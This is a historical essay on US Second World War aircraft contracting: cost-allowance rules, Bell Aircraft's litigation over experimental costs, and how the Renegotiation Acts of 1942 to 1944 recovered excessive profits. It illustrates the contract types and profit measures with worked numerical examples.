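T.D. 5000 let a company charge a contract for materials, labor and other direct expenses, plus a proper share of the indirect expenses necessary to the work, including management, insurance, property taxes and depreciation. The company could also charge royalties and a reasonable part of its earlier experimental costs, if it spread them over its production according to a consistent plan. It could not charge losses on other contracts.

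In 1942 the War and Navy Departments issued a pamphlet that explained their cost principles in more detail. It let companies spread the cost of dies, patterns and special tools across the contracts that used them. It also accepted certain charitable contributions as costs, which later caused much litigation. Nash-Kelvinator's contract incorporated the pamphlet, but the Navy still refused to reimburse the company for its contributions. The Navy's contract appeals board ruled for the company in 1947, reasoning that the Navy could have left the paragraph on contributions out of the contract.

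Consolidated Vultee won a similar appeal and the Navy agreed to pay, but GAO blocked the payment and the company had to sue. The sums were presumably small compared with the cost of a bomber program, but a contractor evidently could not count on being reimbursed even after its customer agreed that an expense was allowable.

In October 1942 the government limited salaries to $25,000 a year after tax, and officials could not count executive pay above that limit as a cost. Congress repealed the limit in 1943. The War Department's audit manual also contains separate rulings on entertainment, advertising, lawyers' fees, employee bonuses, plant newspapers and the income from vending machines.

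### Who paid for the earlier experiments

The largest dispute over Bell's contracts concerned money it had spent before signing them. Between 1936 and 1938 Bell agreed to build 16 experimental and test aircraft at fixed prices totaling about $4.05 million. They were the first P-39 and 15 aircraft of two types, the Airacuda and the Airabonita, that never went into production. Bell spent about $1.5 million more on the 16 aircraft than the government paid. In 1939 and 1940 it spent another $1.9 million on special tools for producing the P-39.

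Bell recorded these sums as assets and planned to charge part of them to each fighter it later sold. In 1941, however, Army officials warned that they might not repay any of the money under the new fixed-fee contracts. Bell therefore charged all of it to its fixed-price contracts by the end of 1942.

The Bureau of Internal Revenue objected to Bell's accounting because it reduced the company's taxable profit on the fixed-price aircraft. The officer handling renegotiation for the Army Air Forces objected for much the same reason. Both held that the aircraft built under fixed-fee contracts should bear their share of the costs. In September 1943 Bell agreed to move about $2.3 million in costs to the fixed-fee contracts, on condition that the Army repay that amount.

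The Army's auditors were divided over whether to pay Bell's experimental costs. An assistant auditor argued that these were losses on earlier contracts, which T.D. 5000 excluded. The resident auditor disagreed, the contracting officer approved $1.3 million, and the Army paid it. The resident auditor and the contracting officer then left the project, and their successors refused to pay the remaining $987,000. In 1944 GAO also objected to the $1.3 million payment, and the finance officer recovered it by withholding other money the government owed Bell.

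Different parts of the government took opposite positions, each of which saved the government money. For taxes and renegotiation, officials said most of the $3.4 million belonged to the fixed-fee contracts. When Bell asked for repayment under those contracts, other officials said all of it belonged to the fixed-price contracts.

The United States Court of Claims awarded Bell the full $2.3 million. The majority reasoned that money spent on an experiment that leads to production orders is an investment, not a loss. The P-39 used a long drive shaft that Bell had developed for the Airacuda and heavy landing gear from the Airabonita, so even the unsuccessful aircraft had contributed to it. T.D. 5000 expressly covered such costs. Bell had left them out of its estimates, but in the majority's view the omission only prevented Bell from claiming a higher fee. If the Army had wanted to exclude the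 costs, it could have said so in the contract.

Judge Madden dissented because neither side had expected the Army to pay. In September 1942 Bell's treasurer had written that the fixed-fee contracts made no provision for these costs, since the government believed Bell's fixed-price orders were large enough to absorb them. Madden called the award a "complete and unexpected windfall". He also calculated that the change in accounting raised Bell's taxes for 1941 to 1945 by only $32,056, because the tax authorities let the company deduct the costs in later years instead.

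Madden explained more convincingly what the parties intended in 1941. Bell had also made $18.3 million on its fixed-price production contracts, before tax and renegotiation, even after charging all the disputed costs to them. The majority had the better textual argument, and its rule is easier to apply because an official who does not want to pay for earlier research can exclude the cost in the contract.

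The government had gained from Bell's research in other ways. It held an irrevocable license to use inventions that Bell developed with government help or to meet government requirements, and it made Bell hand over about $692,000 in royalties that another manufacturer had paid to use Bell's patents.

In *United States v. Bell Aircraft Corp* (1952), the Supreme Court affirmed the judgment for Bell by an equally divided vote, which set no precedent for other contractors. Bell had promised during renegotiation to return another $667,000 of its 1942 profits, less a tax credit, if the government finally repaid these costs, so the award also made that payment due.

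### How much risk the contractor bore

Bell signed the first of these contracts in August 1941, and the dispute over its costs ended in October 1952. The disputed amount under that contract was $1.47 million, about a third of its fee. Manufacturers had reason to worry about disallowed costs, because a contract's fee was small compared with its costs. If the government disallowed 1% of the costs on a contract with a 6% fee, the company lost a sixth of its profit, or a quarter if the fee was 4%.

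A 1% cost overrun lost a company with a fixed-price contract as much as a 1% disallowance lost a fixed-fee contractor, and overruns could be much larger than 1%. A contractor with a 4% fixed fee would lose money only if the government disallowed more than 4% of its costs. The Army's auditors rejected only 1.4% of Bell's experimental and tooling costs as improper in themselves. The rest of that dispute was about which contracts the costs should be charged to. Bell may not have been typical, but this suggests that ordinary disallowances were a smaller risk than a bad estimate.

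The contractor also had little of its own money at stake. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, the most common arrangement was for the government to build a new plant at its own cost and lease it to a company to run. The hypothetical company from earlier sections, with a net worth of $10 million and sales of $200 million, would earn about $7.7 million a year before tax from a 4% fee, or 77% of its net worth, with little chance of a loss.

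The case for a low fee was strong, at least for established production in a government plant. Manufacturers had stronger grounds for complaining about delay and inconsistency. Bell could not have known in 1941 that one contracting officer would approve an expense and the next would refuse it, or that GAO would reverse a payment almost a year later. A long delay could hurt a company with little cash almost as much as a refusal.

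### What happened when costs changed

The table below compares pre-tax profit, in millions of dollars, under four kinds of contract. In each case the estimated cost is $100 million and the expected profit is 5%. The last column shows an incentive contract, under which the company keeps 20% of any saving below the estimate and bears 20% of any overrun.

| Actual cost | Fixed price of 105 | Cost plus 5% of cost | Cost plus fixed fee of 5 | Incentive contract |
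|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 25 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 120 | −15 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

If the company cuts the cost to $80 million, the government pays $105 million under the fixed price but only $85 million under a contract with a $5 million fixed fee. The cost of a new aircraft was likely to fall as the factory learned to build it, and a fixed fee passed the whole saving to the government. However, the company might not have achieved the same saving without a reward for cutting costs.

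The Senate committee that Harry Truman led from 1941 criticized fixed-fee contracts for giving contractors too little reason to economize, beginning with its investigation of Army camp construction. A company with such a contract could keep spare workers in case it needed them later, or pay a supplier too much for quick delivery, and bill the government. Auditors could reject a false or improper expense, but they found it much harder to show that a factory needed only nine workers where it employed ten.

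Fixed-fee contractors had some reasons to control costs. They wanted further orders, they had to finance their expenses until the government repaid them, and officials could consider their efficiency during renegotiation. Bell made many changes to the P-39 to reduce its cost and make it easier to produce. According to *The Production Record*, the aircraft's average cost fell by 27% between 1942 and 1944, to $50,666. Average cost fell by 24% for the P-40, 19% for the P-38 and P-47, and 12% for the P-51.

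Bell was building the P-39 largely under fixed-fee contracts in those years, so these contracts did not prevent a large fall in cost. The evidence supports little more than that, because the official figures do not show which contracts covered the other fighters and probably include equipment that the aircraft companies did not make. The P-39 might have become even cheaper if Bell had kept part of the savings.

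Critics also often objected that fixed-fee contracts rewarded inflated estimates. In the example above, a company that persuades officials to raise the estimate from $100 million to $110 million increases its fee by $500,000. This is a real fault, but the same inflated estimate would add $2.5 million to the company's profit under the incentive contract and $10.5 million under the fixed-price contract. The more a contract rewards a company for beating the estimate, the more the company gains from a high estimate, as Bethlehem's shipbuilding contracts had shown in the First World War.

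High wartime taxes also reduced the advantage of fixed-price and incentive contracts. Bell's taxes averaged about 70% of its net income, according to the United States Court of Claims. At that rate, a company that saved $1 million would keep about $300,000 under a fixed price, $60,000 under the 20% incentive contract, and nothing under a fixed fee. Renegotiation could reduce the first two amounts further.

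### Incentive contracts and the return to fixed prices

An incentive contract lies between a fixed-fee contract and a fixed-price one. The parties agree on a target cost, a target profit and the company's share of any difference between target and actual cost:

profit = target profit + company's share × (target cost − actual cost)

A contract is fixed-fee if the company's share of cost overruns is zero, and fixed-price if its share is 100%. Officials could choose a low share when costs were very uncertain and a higher one when they had better information. They could also set a maximum price, above which the company would bear the whole overrun.

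Later in the war, the Army Air Forces tried to move established production to fixed-price and incentive contracts. By then companies had built thousands of aircraft and officials had detailed records of what they cost, so the original reason for a fixed fee was weaker. The change was far from complete at Bell. In January 1944 the Army ordered another 2,470 P-63s and equivalent spare parts, and it later added this order to one of the company's fixed-fee contracts. Two of those contracts ran until the government terminated them on August 14, 1945.

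Fixed-fee contracts remained useful for experimental work. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *The Lycoming XR-7755* describes one for a very large experimental engine, which the Army approved in August 1944 at an estimated cost of $3,651,575. In the late 1930s, the Army had bought Bell's experimental fighters at fixed prices, and Bell had to cover the overruns and spend years trying to recover the money. With a fixed fee, the government could pay for an uncertain experiment as the work went on, instead of arguing later about which production contract should bear the cost.

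*The Jetmakers* reports that after the war, officials planned to use fixed-fee contracts early in a program and negotiate fixed prices for later production, once the learning curve let them estimate costs fairly reliably. It also judges that fixed-fee contracts had worked well compared with the percentage contracts of the First World War. That is a low standard, but the plan made sense because it used each kind of contract where it was least likely to go wrong.

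The plan still depended on officials knowing what the next group of aircraft should cost. A company negotiating a fixed price knew much more about this than officials did, and had a strong reason to keep the estimate high. Incentive contracts had the same problem. In the 1960s, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara took the smaller cost overruns under incentive contracts as a sign that these contracts made companies more efficient. But a company can also avoid an overrun by negotiating a higher target cost. The government may then pay more for the same aircraft, even though the contract appears to have saved money.

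## The 1942 Renegotiation Act and its procedure

Renegotiation let officials put off deciding how much profit to allow until they knew what the work had cost. Army procurement staff began doing this by agreement in early 1942. Congress made it compulsory that April through a hastily written provision in a spending bill, which grew over the next two years into a yearly review of companies' war business.

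### Why Congress acted

In the weeks after Pearl Harbor, contracting officers had to place orders faster than anyone could estimate costs. In *Renegotiation and Procurement*, Marbury and Bowie compare the pricing of that period to a game played blindfolded. Both were lawyers on the Army's procurement staff, which wanted an alternative to fixed-fee contracts.

In March 1942 the War Department approved two new clauses for fixed-price contracts. One lowered the price automatically if a test run of production cost less than the company had estimated. Under the other, the original "renegotiation clause", the two sides agreed on a new price, higher or lower, after part of the work was done. Officials wanted to make these adjustments early in a contract so the company would still profit from any later savings.

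The clauses did not cover contracts already signed, some of which were proving extremely profitable. The War Department began asking the companies holding those contracts for voluntary price cuts, one of which it expected to save $40 million. On April 25 it set up a price adjustment board to handle the work.

Carl Vinson's House Naval Affairs Committee was also looking at profits. For the survey of Navy business mentioned earlier, it had sent questionnaires to 5,198 contractors. According to Time's *The Profiteering*, only 2,300 had replied when the committee reported early in 1942, so the modest average profits it found may have left out some of the worst cases.

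That spring the committee found a more newsworthy example in Jack and Heintz, a maker of airplane starters in Bedford, Ohio. The boss's secretary, Adelaide Bowman, testified that she received $39,356 in salary and bonuses the year before. According to Time's *Wonderful Man*, she explained what she did for it by saying, "I just work." The company then promised to keep no more than a 6% profit, return the rest to the Army and Navy every year, and cut the pay of its three top executives.

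Any limit on profit alone has a weakness, because a company can pay its profit out as salaries and bonuses, which then count as costs. One company's payroll exposed this weakness, though it is poor evidence about war contractors in general.

The Supreme Court added to the pressure in February 1942, when it told the government in the Bethlehem shipbuilding case to look to Congress, not the courts, for new laws against war profiteering. Marbury and Bowie count this decision among the reasons for what happened next.

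### The 6% proposal

Congress could have returned to a percentage cap. A bill before the Naval Affairs Committee already contained a limit on profits. In *Statement Before Naval Affairs Committee*, Gore (1942) reminded the committee's members that a campaign for a price-control law with a similar ceiling had failed the previous fall.

On March 28 Representative Francis Case of South Dakota offered an amendment to a defense spending bill that would have introduced a form of case-by-case review. It would have withheld the final payment on a contract until the company certified its costs and signed an agreement for "renegotiation and reimbursement" that satisfied the department. The amendment met a point of order because a spending bill was not supposed to give officials new powers of this kind. Case then rewrote it to require companies to return "profits in excess of 6 percent", without specifying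 what the 6% was a percentage of. The House adopted it by 70 votes to 8.

The flat limit therefore entered the bill to get around a procedural objection, and the House did not debate whether 6% was the right figure. In 1940, aircraft companies had refused to sign contracts under a higher limit of 8%.

Aircraft makers had already objected to such limits. *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010), a history of renegotiation, cites a letter to Senator Truman from John Gaty, general manager of Beech Aircraft, about a proposed profit limit of 7% of cost in the fall of 1941. The limit would presumably have left Beech about 1.5% after taxes, and Gaty argued that the industry could not survive the return to peace on such margins.

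The departments protested at once. The War, Navy and Treasury Departments and the Maritime Commission later explained that they believed a flat limit virtually turned every contract into a cost-plus contract and allowed the same profit margin to companies that needed very different amounts of capital, skill and work to make their sales. They had a good case, since the 1940 cap had both problems. But they admitted that renegotiation made certainty almost impossible. Under a flat limit, a company at least knew in advance the highest profit it could keep.

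### What Congress enacted

The departments drafted a substitute at the request of the Senate subcommittee handling the bill. It would have let officials decide which contracts needed a renegotiation clause, and it mostly concerned money the government had not yet paid. According to Marbury and Bowie, the substitute gave the government no power to impose a result.

Congress dropped the 6% limit but made the substitute much stronger. The statute, reprinted by OpenJurist, covered contracts with the War Department, the Navy Department and the Maritime Commission, and their subcontracts. It applied to both existing and new contracts, unless the government had made the final payment before April 28, 1942.

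Every new contract above $100,000 had to contain a clause providing for renegotiation once officials could determine the profit "with reasonable certainty". The contractor had to put a similar clause in its subcontracts above $100,000. Officials could also review contracts below this threshold and contracts without the clause.

If the head of a department believed that a company had made excessive profits, or was likely to, the department could do three things:

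- require the company to renegotiate the price;
- withhold the excess from money it still owed the company;
- recover any excess it had already paid, if necessary by suing for it as a debt.

Congress also told officials not to allow for unreasonable salaries and bonuses, excessive reserves, or other unreasonable costs. This instruction addressed the problem at Jack and Heintz, at least on paper.

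The law did not at first define excessive profits. In October 1942 Congress defined them as any amount "found as a result of renegotiation to represent excessive profits", which Time magazine called a masterpiece of ambiguity. In practice, officials used a list of factors that the War Department had issued in August.

All the money companies refunded went to the Treasury, so a department could not spend it. A cut in future prices, however, let the department buy more with the money it had, which gave procurement officials their own reason to prefer price cuts to refunds.

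### From single contracts to a whole year's business

Congress had written the law as if officials would renegotiate one contract at a time. By late 1942 there were about 3,000,000 war contracts, by Time's count, and companies could remain liable on each until three years after the war. Many companies hesitated to sign contracts on those terms.

The departments adopted "overall" renegotiation, in which they looked at the profit on all of a company's war business for a fiscal year and made one settlement for the whole period. A company could set its losses on some war contracts against its profits on others, and neither side had to divide every overhead expense among hundreds of orders.

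Officials usually waited to renegotiate until the year was over and the accounts were ready, which was too late to influence what the company had spent. Marbury and Bowie concluded that renegotiation had become "merely a discretionary excess profits tax" of 100%. They were defending a competing approach, the early price adjustments their own department had started with, but their argument about incentives is sound. A company that expects to lose most of any extra profit has little reason to cut its costs, and a contracting officer who expects a refund has less reason to bargain hard at the start. Some contracts had two similarly worded renegotiation clauses, one for the yearly review and one for adjusting the price while work was under way.

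In September 1942 Senator Walter George, who chaired the Finance Committee, proposed replacing renegotiation with a flat limit on profits after tax. George had earlier predicted that Congress would repeal the law because it would prove "utterly unworkable". The departments repeated their objections to flat limits and offered amendments instead, which Congress adopted on October 21.

The October amendments confirmed that officials could treat a company's contracts as a group. They exempted companies with no more than $100,000 of war business in a year, and let officials exempt contracts whose profits they could judge reliably in advance. If a company filed its accounts, officials had a year to notify it that its profits might be excessive and another 60 days to open the case. If they missed either deadline, the company owed nothing for the period covered.

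Congress widened the law in 1942 and 1943. Amendments in October 1942 added the Treasury's contracts, and an act of July 1, 1943, added those of four government corporations that financed war plants or bought raw materials. Two weeks later, Congress passed another act aimed at excessive fees for helping companies win war contracts. It subjected brokers who earned more than $25,000 a year in such fees to renegotiation.

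### Repricing

The October amendments also let officials rely less on refunds and more on repricing. In January 1943 the War Department authorized clauses that divided a contract into periods of three to six months. At the end of each period, the company reported its costs and the two sides set a price for the next one. If the contracting officer considered the price fair, the company's profit for that period could be exempt from the yearly review.

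Suppose a company sells 100 aircraft in a quarter at $50,000 each and expects them to cost $46,000 each. During the quarter it gets the cost down to $42,000, so it earns $800,000 instead of $400,000, and with an exemption it keeps the full amount before tax. The two sides then agree on a price of $46,500 for the next quarter. The government saves $350,000 on the next 100 aircraft, and the company earns $4,500 on each one, slightly more than the $4,000 it had expected at first.

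Periodic repricing kept more of a fixed price's incentive to cut costs than the yearly review did, and it still gave the government part of the savings from the learning curve. But it worked only for large contracts and for companies with good cost records. It also gave companies some reason to delay a saving until just after officials had set the next price. Marbury and Bowie expected officials to keep relying on refunds for many products because cost data were scarce.

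### The 1944 act

Congress rewrote the whole law in the Revenue Act of 1943, which it passed over President Roosevelt's veto on February 25, 1944. The new rules mostly applied to fiscal years ending after June 30, 1943. *Comparison of the Renegotiation Act Before and After Its Amendment* (Stratton, 1943), a congressional staff document, describes how the House bill separated the renegotiation of past profits from the repricing of future work, which the old law had combined.

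The main changes since 1942 were these:

| | April 1942 | October 1942 | February 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials reviewed | The contract price | One contract or a group | The year's war business, unless the company asked for separate review |
| Companies exempt because of size | None | Up to $100,000 of war business a year | Up to $500,000 |
| Who made the decision | Head of the department | Head of the department | War Contracts Price Adjustment Board, which could delegate |
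| Appeal named in the law | None | None | Tax Court, within 90 days |

The new board had six members and could hand cases back to the departments, which already had the staff to deal with them. A company could ask for a written statement of the facts and reasons behind a decision. Congress also put a list of factors into the law. It exempted farm products and charitable organizations, but these exemptions made little difference to aircraft manufacturers.

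The Tax Court, which normally heard disputes over federal taxes, considered each case from the beginning. It could set a lower or higher figure than the board had, so an appeal carried some risk. Congress had rejected the departments' proposal that appeals go to the Court of Claims and succeed only if officials had made a mistake of law or acted fraudulently, arbitrarily or with gross error.

The House bill would have let companies reopen agreements they had already signed. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Data on Renegotiation of Contracts* (1943), the departments warned that this would put thousands of agreements in doubt. They won the argument, and the final act allowed appeals only by companies that had not agreed to a settlement.

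In June 1945 Congress extended the law to the end of that year.

### How a case proceeded

Boyd's *Administrative Machinery and Procedures for Renegotiation* describes the Army's procedure in late 1943. Boyd served on the War Department's price adjustment board, so the account describes how officials meant the system to work. To see the steps in order, suppose a parts manufacturer in Los Angeles had sales of $12 million in 1942.

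One office in the War Department assigned companies to departments for renegotiation, acting on behalf of all the departments. It learned about companies from summaries of their tax returns, from contracting officers, and from a letter of inquiry it sent to those that might have made excessive profits. Two analysts independently reviewed the replies. The office normally sent companies that made similar products to the same department, and that department's settlement bound all the others. This company makes aircraft parts, so its case goes to the Army Air Forces. Their renegotiation headquarters at Wright Field in Dayton, Ohio, passes it to the Los Angeles district, one of five with a price adjustment section.

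The company files its balance sheets and income statements for 1941, 1942 and 1943 to date. It describes its prewar business, its affiliates, and any loans or factories the government has provided. It also lists everyone it has paid more than $10,000 a year since 1940 and explains any money it has set aside for converting back to peacetime work.

Only war business was open to renegotiation, so a company had to divide its sales and costs between war and civilian work. Officials usually relied on reports by the company's own outside accountants and did not audit the books or examine the division closely unless something looked wrong. This was far less work than checking every voucher on a fixed-fee contract, but it left room for error. For example, if a company with $9 million of war sales and $7.2 million of war costs moved $200,000 of overhead from its civilian business to its war business,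 the profit under review would fall from $1.8 million to $1.6 million.

Officials also kept a company's fixed-price profits separate from its fees on fixed-fee contracts. An aircraft manufacturer with both kinds of contract therefore had two calculations for the same year.

**Staff report and offer.** A cost analyst writes up the figures, and a negotiator, who may not hold any interest in the company, takes the case to a board in the district office. The board must approve a proposal before the negotiator makes it. Suppose the board decides to ask for $1 million.

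The Army Air Forces tried to visit every contractor's plant and hold at least one meeting at the company's office. The negotiator explained the law and the proposal, and the company argued that its profits were reasonable. The two sides could meet several times. In this example, they settle on $800,000.

A company's directors passed a resolution authorizing the settlement, and an officer signed the agreement. If the company's total sales were above $10 million, the agreement also needed approval from the War Department's board in Washington. Once an agreement was final, officials could reopen it only for fraud, or if it relied on estimates that turned out to be badly wrong. A company with no excessive profits received a clearance notice instead of an agreement.

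The company can pay the $800,000 refund at once or in installments, normally by the end of the following fiscal year, with a credit for the federal tax it has already paid on that money. If its current prices are still too high, officials must also arrange a reduction on future deliveries. The refund is about 9% of war sales, so they might ask for a 9% cut, although costs may have changed since 1942. They could instead lower the prices of particular parts or ask for a minimum dollar amount of savings. The company can still be reviewed again the next year.

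In September 1943 the Army had about 1,800 people working on renegotiation, including roughly 800 clerks. The Army Air Forces accounted for 390 of the total. According to Boyd, the specialists came from private business and wanted to return to it after the war. They knew how companies worked, but critics could reasonably ask how hard they would press firms like their former employers.

### Reaching subcontractors

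Much of the money in an aircraft contract went to suppliers that never dealt with the government. The October 1942 amendments defined a subcontract as any order for work or articles required to perform another contract or subcontract, so the law applied to suppliers several steps below the aircraft manufacturer.

The government negotiated with the subcontractor directly. The subcontractor could pay a refund straight to the government, or officials could order its customer to withhold the money, in which case the customer no longer owed it to the subcontractor. If the subcontractor instead cut the price of a landing gear by $500, an aircraft company with a fixed-price contract would earn $500 more, so the departments made the aircraft company pass the saving on to the government. Under a fixed-fee contract, the saving went to the government automatically.

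Three small firms later challenged the law, and their cases show how broadly it applied. The Supreme Court's opinion, *Lichter v. U. S* (Burton, 1948), describes a Los Angeles company that made precision parts and tools for war contractors. None of its contracts exceeded $99,000, but officials found $628,373 of its 1943 profits excessive. Another firm combed wool for private customers and knew only that some of the wool would end up in government orders.

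### Lincoln Electric and the companies that refused

If a company would not agree, its case moved up through the Army or Navy until it reached the department's Under Secretary, who could set the amount by order. Officials could then withhold the money from the company's contracts or from payments its customers owed it. They could also demand cost statements under penalty of law.

Some companies tried to delay, hoping Congress would change the law. In July 1943 the Under Secretaries of War and the Navy announced that departments should refer such cases to them immediately.

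Two months later, on September 24, James F. Lincoln came to Washington to meet Navy officials, who wanted to discuss how much of his company's 1942 profit was fair. Lincoln was president and owner of the Lincoln Electric Company of Cleveland, a leading supplier of welding equipment, whose sales had boomed as shipbuilders and aircraft companies expanded. The two sides had already spent a year on correspondence and preparation, and Lincoln had made clear that he objected to the whole proceeding.

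*Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* puts the refund at $3.25 million, but only about $600,000 after taxes, because the company would have paid most of the money in tax anyway. Lincoln could have signed and ended the matter, but he argued his case in letters to Under Secretary of the Navy James Forrestal and in a pamphlet, which the Congressional Record printed in October. The company also sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 1948, six years after the company had earned the profits. Lincoln evidently cared about more than the money, although $600,000 was a substantial sum.

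Like Lincoln, the Minneapolis company Northern Pump opposed the act, and in 1942 it published a pamphlet entitled *Dictatorship over United States Industry*. The New York State Chamber of Commerce called for the act's repeal that October.

### Caseloads and delays

Burton wrote in 1948 that most cases had ended in agreement. By December 1943 the departments had signed thousands of agreements, which provided for more than $5 billion in refunds and price cuts before tax.

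Companies that agreed to a reduction did not necessarily think it was fair. A company that refused could be ordered to give up the same amount or more, and it might have to fight the government in court while depending on it for most of its sales. But many companies had not expected such large profits, and the War Department had obtained voluntary price cuts before the law existed, so at least some would probably have agreed to a reduction without the threat.

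Cases could take a long time. Lincoln Electric waited a year for its meeting, and in September 1943 Bell was still settling which contracts should bear costs from 1942 and earlier. For the three firms in the Supreme Court case, the government issued its orders 12 to 26 months after the fiscal year concerned ended, though these cases were disputed and probably slower than most.

The 1943 House bill set time limits that the departments broadly accepted. It required officials to open a case within a year of the end of the company's fiscal year, or of its financial filing if that came later, and to finish within another year. Even on that schedule, a company could wait two years or more to learn how much of its profit it could keep, and meanwhile had to decide how much cash to set aside for a refund.

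## How officials decided that a profit was excessive

The 1942 law did not define excessive profits, so officials worked from lists of factors. The departments published a joint list in March 1943, and the 1944 act contained another. Neither list gave a rate of profit.

Officials tried to work out the price the two sides would have agreed on if they had known the costs in advance. *Renegotiation*, Wilson's 1943 survey of the arguments for and against the law, quotes Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson giving Congress much the same explanation. A finding of excessive profits therefore did not mean that the company had cheated or that the contracting officer had bargained badly. But a company that knows its costs in advance takes little risk, and risk is one of the main reasons for paying a profit, so officials had to allow for risk separately.

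### The factors and the evidence

The 1944 list included six specific factors: efficiency, the reasonableness of costs and profits, capital, risk, contribution to the war effort, and the character of the business. It also included any other factor that the public interest and fair dealing might require.

Officials judged a company's efficiency by its output, quality, costs, and use of materials and labor. They also considered whether it had cut its prices and how those prices compared with other manufacturers'. In *Pricing in War Contracts*, Lloyd, who was a pricing official at the War Department, gives an example from its procurement work. Three companies made the same item in 1942. Between March and December, the cheapest cut its price by 26%, from $52.50 to $38.69, and the most expensive cut its price by 9%, from $58.50 to $53.39. The third still charged about $56, which gave officials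 a reason to ask what had happened to its savings.

Comparing price trends worked better than comparing prices, because officials could expect two factories to improve even if they started with very different costs. But Lloyd warned that officials had to adjust the figures if the government had given one company free materials, a plant or advance payments.

Improvement across a whole industry was weaker evidence of any one company's efficiency. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America pointed out that West Coast manufacturers cut the direct labor in a pound of airframe from 1.67 hours to 0.87 during 1943, but a company that had improved only as much as the others could hardly claim to be unusually efficient.

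Under the second heading, officials compared a company's profit margin with its own margin before the war and with its industry's. The comparison was most useful when the company still made much the same product, and in December 1943 the departments asked Congress to add product similarity to the list, according to the Senate Finance Committee. Officials did not accept that a company was entitled to its full peacetime margin, which it had earned under competition. Aircraft manufacturers had little to gain from the comparison because their average earnings in the late 1930s had been low.

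The War, Navy and Treasury Departments and the Maritime Commission held that profit margins should fall as sales rose, particularly if a company's sales were abnormally large for its own capital and plant. A company whose sales rose from $10 million to $100 million while its margin fell from 10% to 5% would still earn five times as much profit. The Chamber disagreed, arguing that larger volume called for larger profits because every extra dollar of sales added to the possible loss, while the companies' capital had hardly grown. Both sides had a point. Long production runs made costs easier to predict, but a 2% error on $100 million of work cost ten times as much as the same error on $10 million.

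Officials assessed a company's risk by considering factors such as inexperience with a new product, material shortages, rising wages, spoiled work, canceled orders, and performance guarantees. They also considered its pricing. If a company had quoted a price close to its expected cost, it had taken a real risk of losing money, so officials treated it more favorably than one that had quoted far above its expected cost. If the price had been so high that the company had risked little, they set its profit closer to the fee it might have received under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract.

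Officials made an exception if a large profit came from lower costs rather than from overpricing. This was very important to aircraft manufacturers, but it was hard to apply. Suppose a company expected an assembly to cost $46,000, charged $50,000, and got the cost down to $36,000. Some of the $10,000 difference between the expected and actual cost might have come from better tooling, some from larger orders, and some from an original estimate that was too high. Cost figures from other plants could help officials separate these causes, but many new products had no such figures.

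Officials counted inventions and technical help to other manufacturers as contributions to the war effort, even if that help was likely to lose the company business after the war. The aircraft companies had a strong claim to this credit. Boeing first flew the B-17 in July 1935, lost the prototype in a crash during Army tests that October, and kept developing the design. During the war, Douglas shared its research on wings and tail surfaces with companies that would become its competitors again. However, some manufacturers had already charged experimental costs to their contracts, as Bell tried to do, so officials had to reward the invention without paying for the same research twice.

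Officials considered the character of the business, which covered its complexity, its use of subcontractors, and how quickly it turned its money over. According to the Chamber, a typical four-engine bomber weighed 56,000 pounds and contained 26,000 parts, many of them made to much finer tolerances than car parts. Subcontracting could count against a company. If a company had $100 million of sales but bought $60 million of parts from others, a 5% profit on sales was 12.5% of the value of its own work. But organizing hundreds of suppliers was a large part of an aircraft manufacturer's job.

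The last factor, the public interest, was the most open to argument. The House committee that wrote the 1943 bill wanted officials to consider the cost of returning to peacetime production under this factor, but the departments strongly objected. The Chamber asked for a regulation that would let makers of a few vital weapons keep enough profit to continue their research. It estimated that one large commercial transport would cost about $15 million to develop.

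This argument concerned what the companies would need, whereas the other factors mostly concerned what they had done and the risks they had taken. The departments had already said in 1943 that a company could not keep excessive profits just because it was short of working capital. If the country needed a strong aircraft industry after the war, Congress could also pay for research directly, although the Chamber doubted that it would.

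### Why there was no formula

Patterson gave the Ways and Means Committee an example of a company that had made $60 million when officials thought $30 million was enough. He did not believe officials could divide the $30 million into, say, $9.9 million for risk and another sum for extra services. The factors also overlapped. A government-owned plant reduced a company's investment, lowered its risk and increased its volume, so a formula with a deduction for each could penalize the company three times for the same plant.

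The departments also resisted explaining their decisions in writing. They told the Senate Finance Committee that a statement of reasons would have to include unfavorable opinions of a company's efficiency, which might cause more argument than the amount of the refund. That was a reasonable concern for officials who wanted to settle cases informally, but without written reasons a company had little to check or dispute. Congress overrode the objection in 1944.

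The Senate Finance Committee's *Renegotiation* (1959) contains a later reform proposal, an amendment that would have made officials describe their view of each factor separately, but still "without evaluating separately in dollars or percentages."

In practice, officials relied on a few general rules, including that margins should fall as volume rose and that profit should be judged before income and excess-profits taxes. Withrow (1942), in *The Control of War Profits in the United States and Canada*, reports that most businesspeople disagreed with the second rule and held that a company had no profit until it had paid its taxes. In *Crucible Steel Casting Co. v. Secretary of Navy*, which reached the Tax Court in 1944, the company complained that the Navy had ignored its federal taxes for 1942.

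Officials had a good reason to judge profits before tax. Suppose two companies do identical work and each makes $1 million, but one pays 40% in tax and the other, because it earned less before the war, pays 80%. The first keeps $600,000. For the second to keep as much, the government would have to allow it a pre-tax profit of $3 million. A standard based on after-tax profit would have made the government pay more to the companies it taxed most heavily, canceling much of the tax. But owners could spend only what was left after tax, so a profit that officials called generous might look very small to them.

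Officials also kept fixed-fee work separate, which affected the result. If a company made $7.5 million on $50 million of fixed-price sales and $2 million in fees on another $50 million, its combined margin was 9.5%, but its margin on the fixed-price contracts was 15%. Combining the two would also have mixed work on which the company could lose heavily with work on which the government repaid most of its costs.

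### Profit on sales and profit on net worth

Officials knew a company's profit as a percentage of both its sales and its net worth, but had no rule for choosing between the two figures. For example, a company with $100 million of sales, $5 million of profit and $10 million of net worth earns 5% on its sales and 50% on its net worth.

Government capital could produce a gap of this size by itself. Suppose the work requires a $40 million plant and $20 million of working capital to pay for wages and materials, and the company has no debts apart from government advances:

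| Who provides the money | Company's net worth | Profit on sales | Profit on net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company provides all of it | $60 million | 5% | 8.3% |
| Government provides the plant | $20 million | 5% | 25% |
| Government provides the plant and advances half the working capital | $10 million | 5% | 50% |

Each company does the same work and earns the same $5 million. A board that looked only at sales would give the third company the same reward as the first for a sixth of the investment. But if the board looked only at net worth and limited the third company's profit to 8.3% of it, the company would keep about $830,000 for running a $100 million business, and a cost error of less than 1% would turn that into a loss.

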